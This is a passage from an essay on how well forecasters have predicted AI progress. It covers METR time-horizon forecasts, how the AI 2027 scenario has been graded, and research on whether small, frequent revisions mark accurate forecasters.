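Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the first forecast on January 14, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 because recent growth might be faster, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she did not take that estimate literally because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the model having solved, at least once, 14 of the 19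 tasks that take people over eight hours.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in November becomes about 50 hours by the end of December. That is twice her January forecast and at most half her March one, so the March forecast may be too high by as much as the January one was too low. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

The 2025 revisions towards later dates have a mixed record. In August 2025 Greenblatt correctly concluded that the leap he had thought possible had not happened. His forecast that time horizons would double every 170 days was less accurate. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it gives about 15 hours by November 2026, while METR's figure is 40 hours. The trend he was looking at, a doubling every 135 days, would have given about 24 hours.

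### How the *AI 2027* scenario has fared

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, and its authors have graded them several times. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the authors had by then dropped some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025.

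One of those was a clear miss. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 75%. Another commenter observed that the model behind *AI 2027* had 80% time horizons reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the figure was still 1.5 hours.

The authors also assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers more than it was. METR's experiment showing a slowdown came out after the scenario, and the AI Futures Project says this is why its estimate for early 2025 was too high. It thinks the speed-up had reached about that level by late 2025.

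Their worst error was expecting AI to become a much more prominent public concern. Results from the opinion survey they chose to track this hardly changed. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey made the same mistake, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the top problem. People who think about AI a lot seem to overestimate how much the public thinks about it.

In August, Kokotajlo used the grades to move his own forecast one month earlier, because at 75% of the scenario's pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The revision was small given that he had direct evidence of his own error, but he already had three other methods that gave later dates.

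The scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress, and the expert panel underestimated it. Hype that reached everyone would have pushed both forecasts too high.

### Do careful forecasters make small revisions?

Without outcomes to check forecasts against, the way people revise might show who is worth listening to. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015 without seeing one another's answers. They split the forecasters at the median by how often they revised and by how far they moved each time, then scored each group on questions they had not used to classify it. Their Brier score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

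| | Frequent revisions | Infrequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.292 | 0.394 |
| Large revisions | 0.374 | 0.432 |

The typical participant made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 points from the first to the second. Superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points at a time. People who logged in only to re-enter the same number were less accurate than others.

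The size and frequency of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. Forecasters who made small revisions started with more accurate forecasts, so they had less to correct. Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate at the start but improved as the question went on, and they read more news. The organisers gave a random half of participants an hour of training in probability, which made their revisions 12% smaller and their forecasts 8–10% more accurate.

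Making smaller revisions would not, by itself, have made most of these forecasters more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated every forecaster's record with revisions 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. With revisions 20–30% larger, they got 0.3% better. About 65% of people would have been more accurate if they had moved further and 25% if they had moved less, so most were slightly underreacting. Yet on Augenblick and Rabin's test, the same forecasts moved too much on average, and only those of people who made small revisions moved by about the right amount. Both can be true, because someone can go back and forth too much and still finish short of where the evidence points.

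Greenblatt's revisions of 10 and 11 points to his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 were as small as a superforecaster's. But he made only two in over a year, while the median question in the tournament lasted 81 days. The comparison may also not apply to his forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their questions mostly depended on subtle, gradual news, and that large revisions may be right when a single event changes a great deal, as in sport or drug trials. A model that doubles the longest measured time horizon in under three weeks is such a case.

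### How little this says about AGI dates

Most of the resolved questions are about test scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong gave six models real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of test results. A forecaster could have predicted every score on that index correctly and still be wrong about when AI will do people's jobs.

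Forecasters who expect AGI at very different dates often agree about the next year's test scores. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about what high scores imply, not how fast scores will rise. In its review of 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks.

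If someone who expects AGI in 2030 gives a test result a 60% chance and someone who expects it in 2060 gives it a 50% chance, seeing that result raises the odds of the first view relative to the second by a factor of only 1.2. Ten independent results like that would raise them about sixfold, but results that all depend on the same few models are far from independent.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
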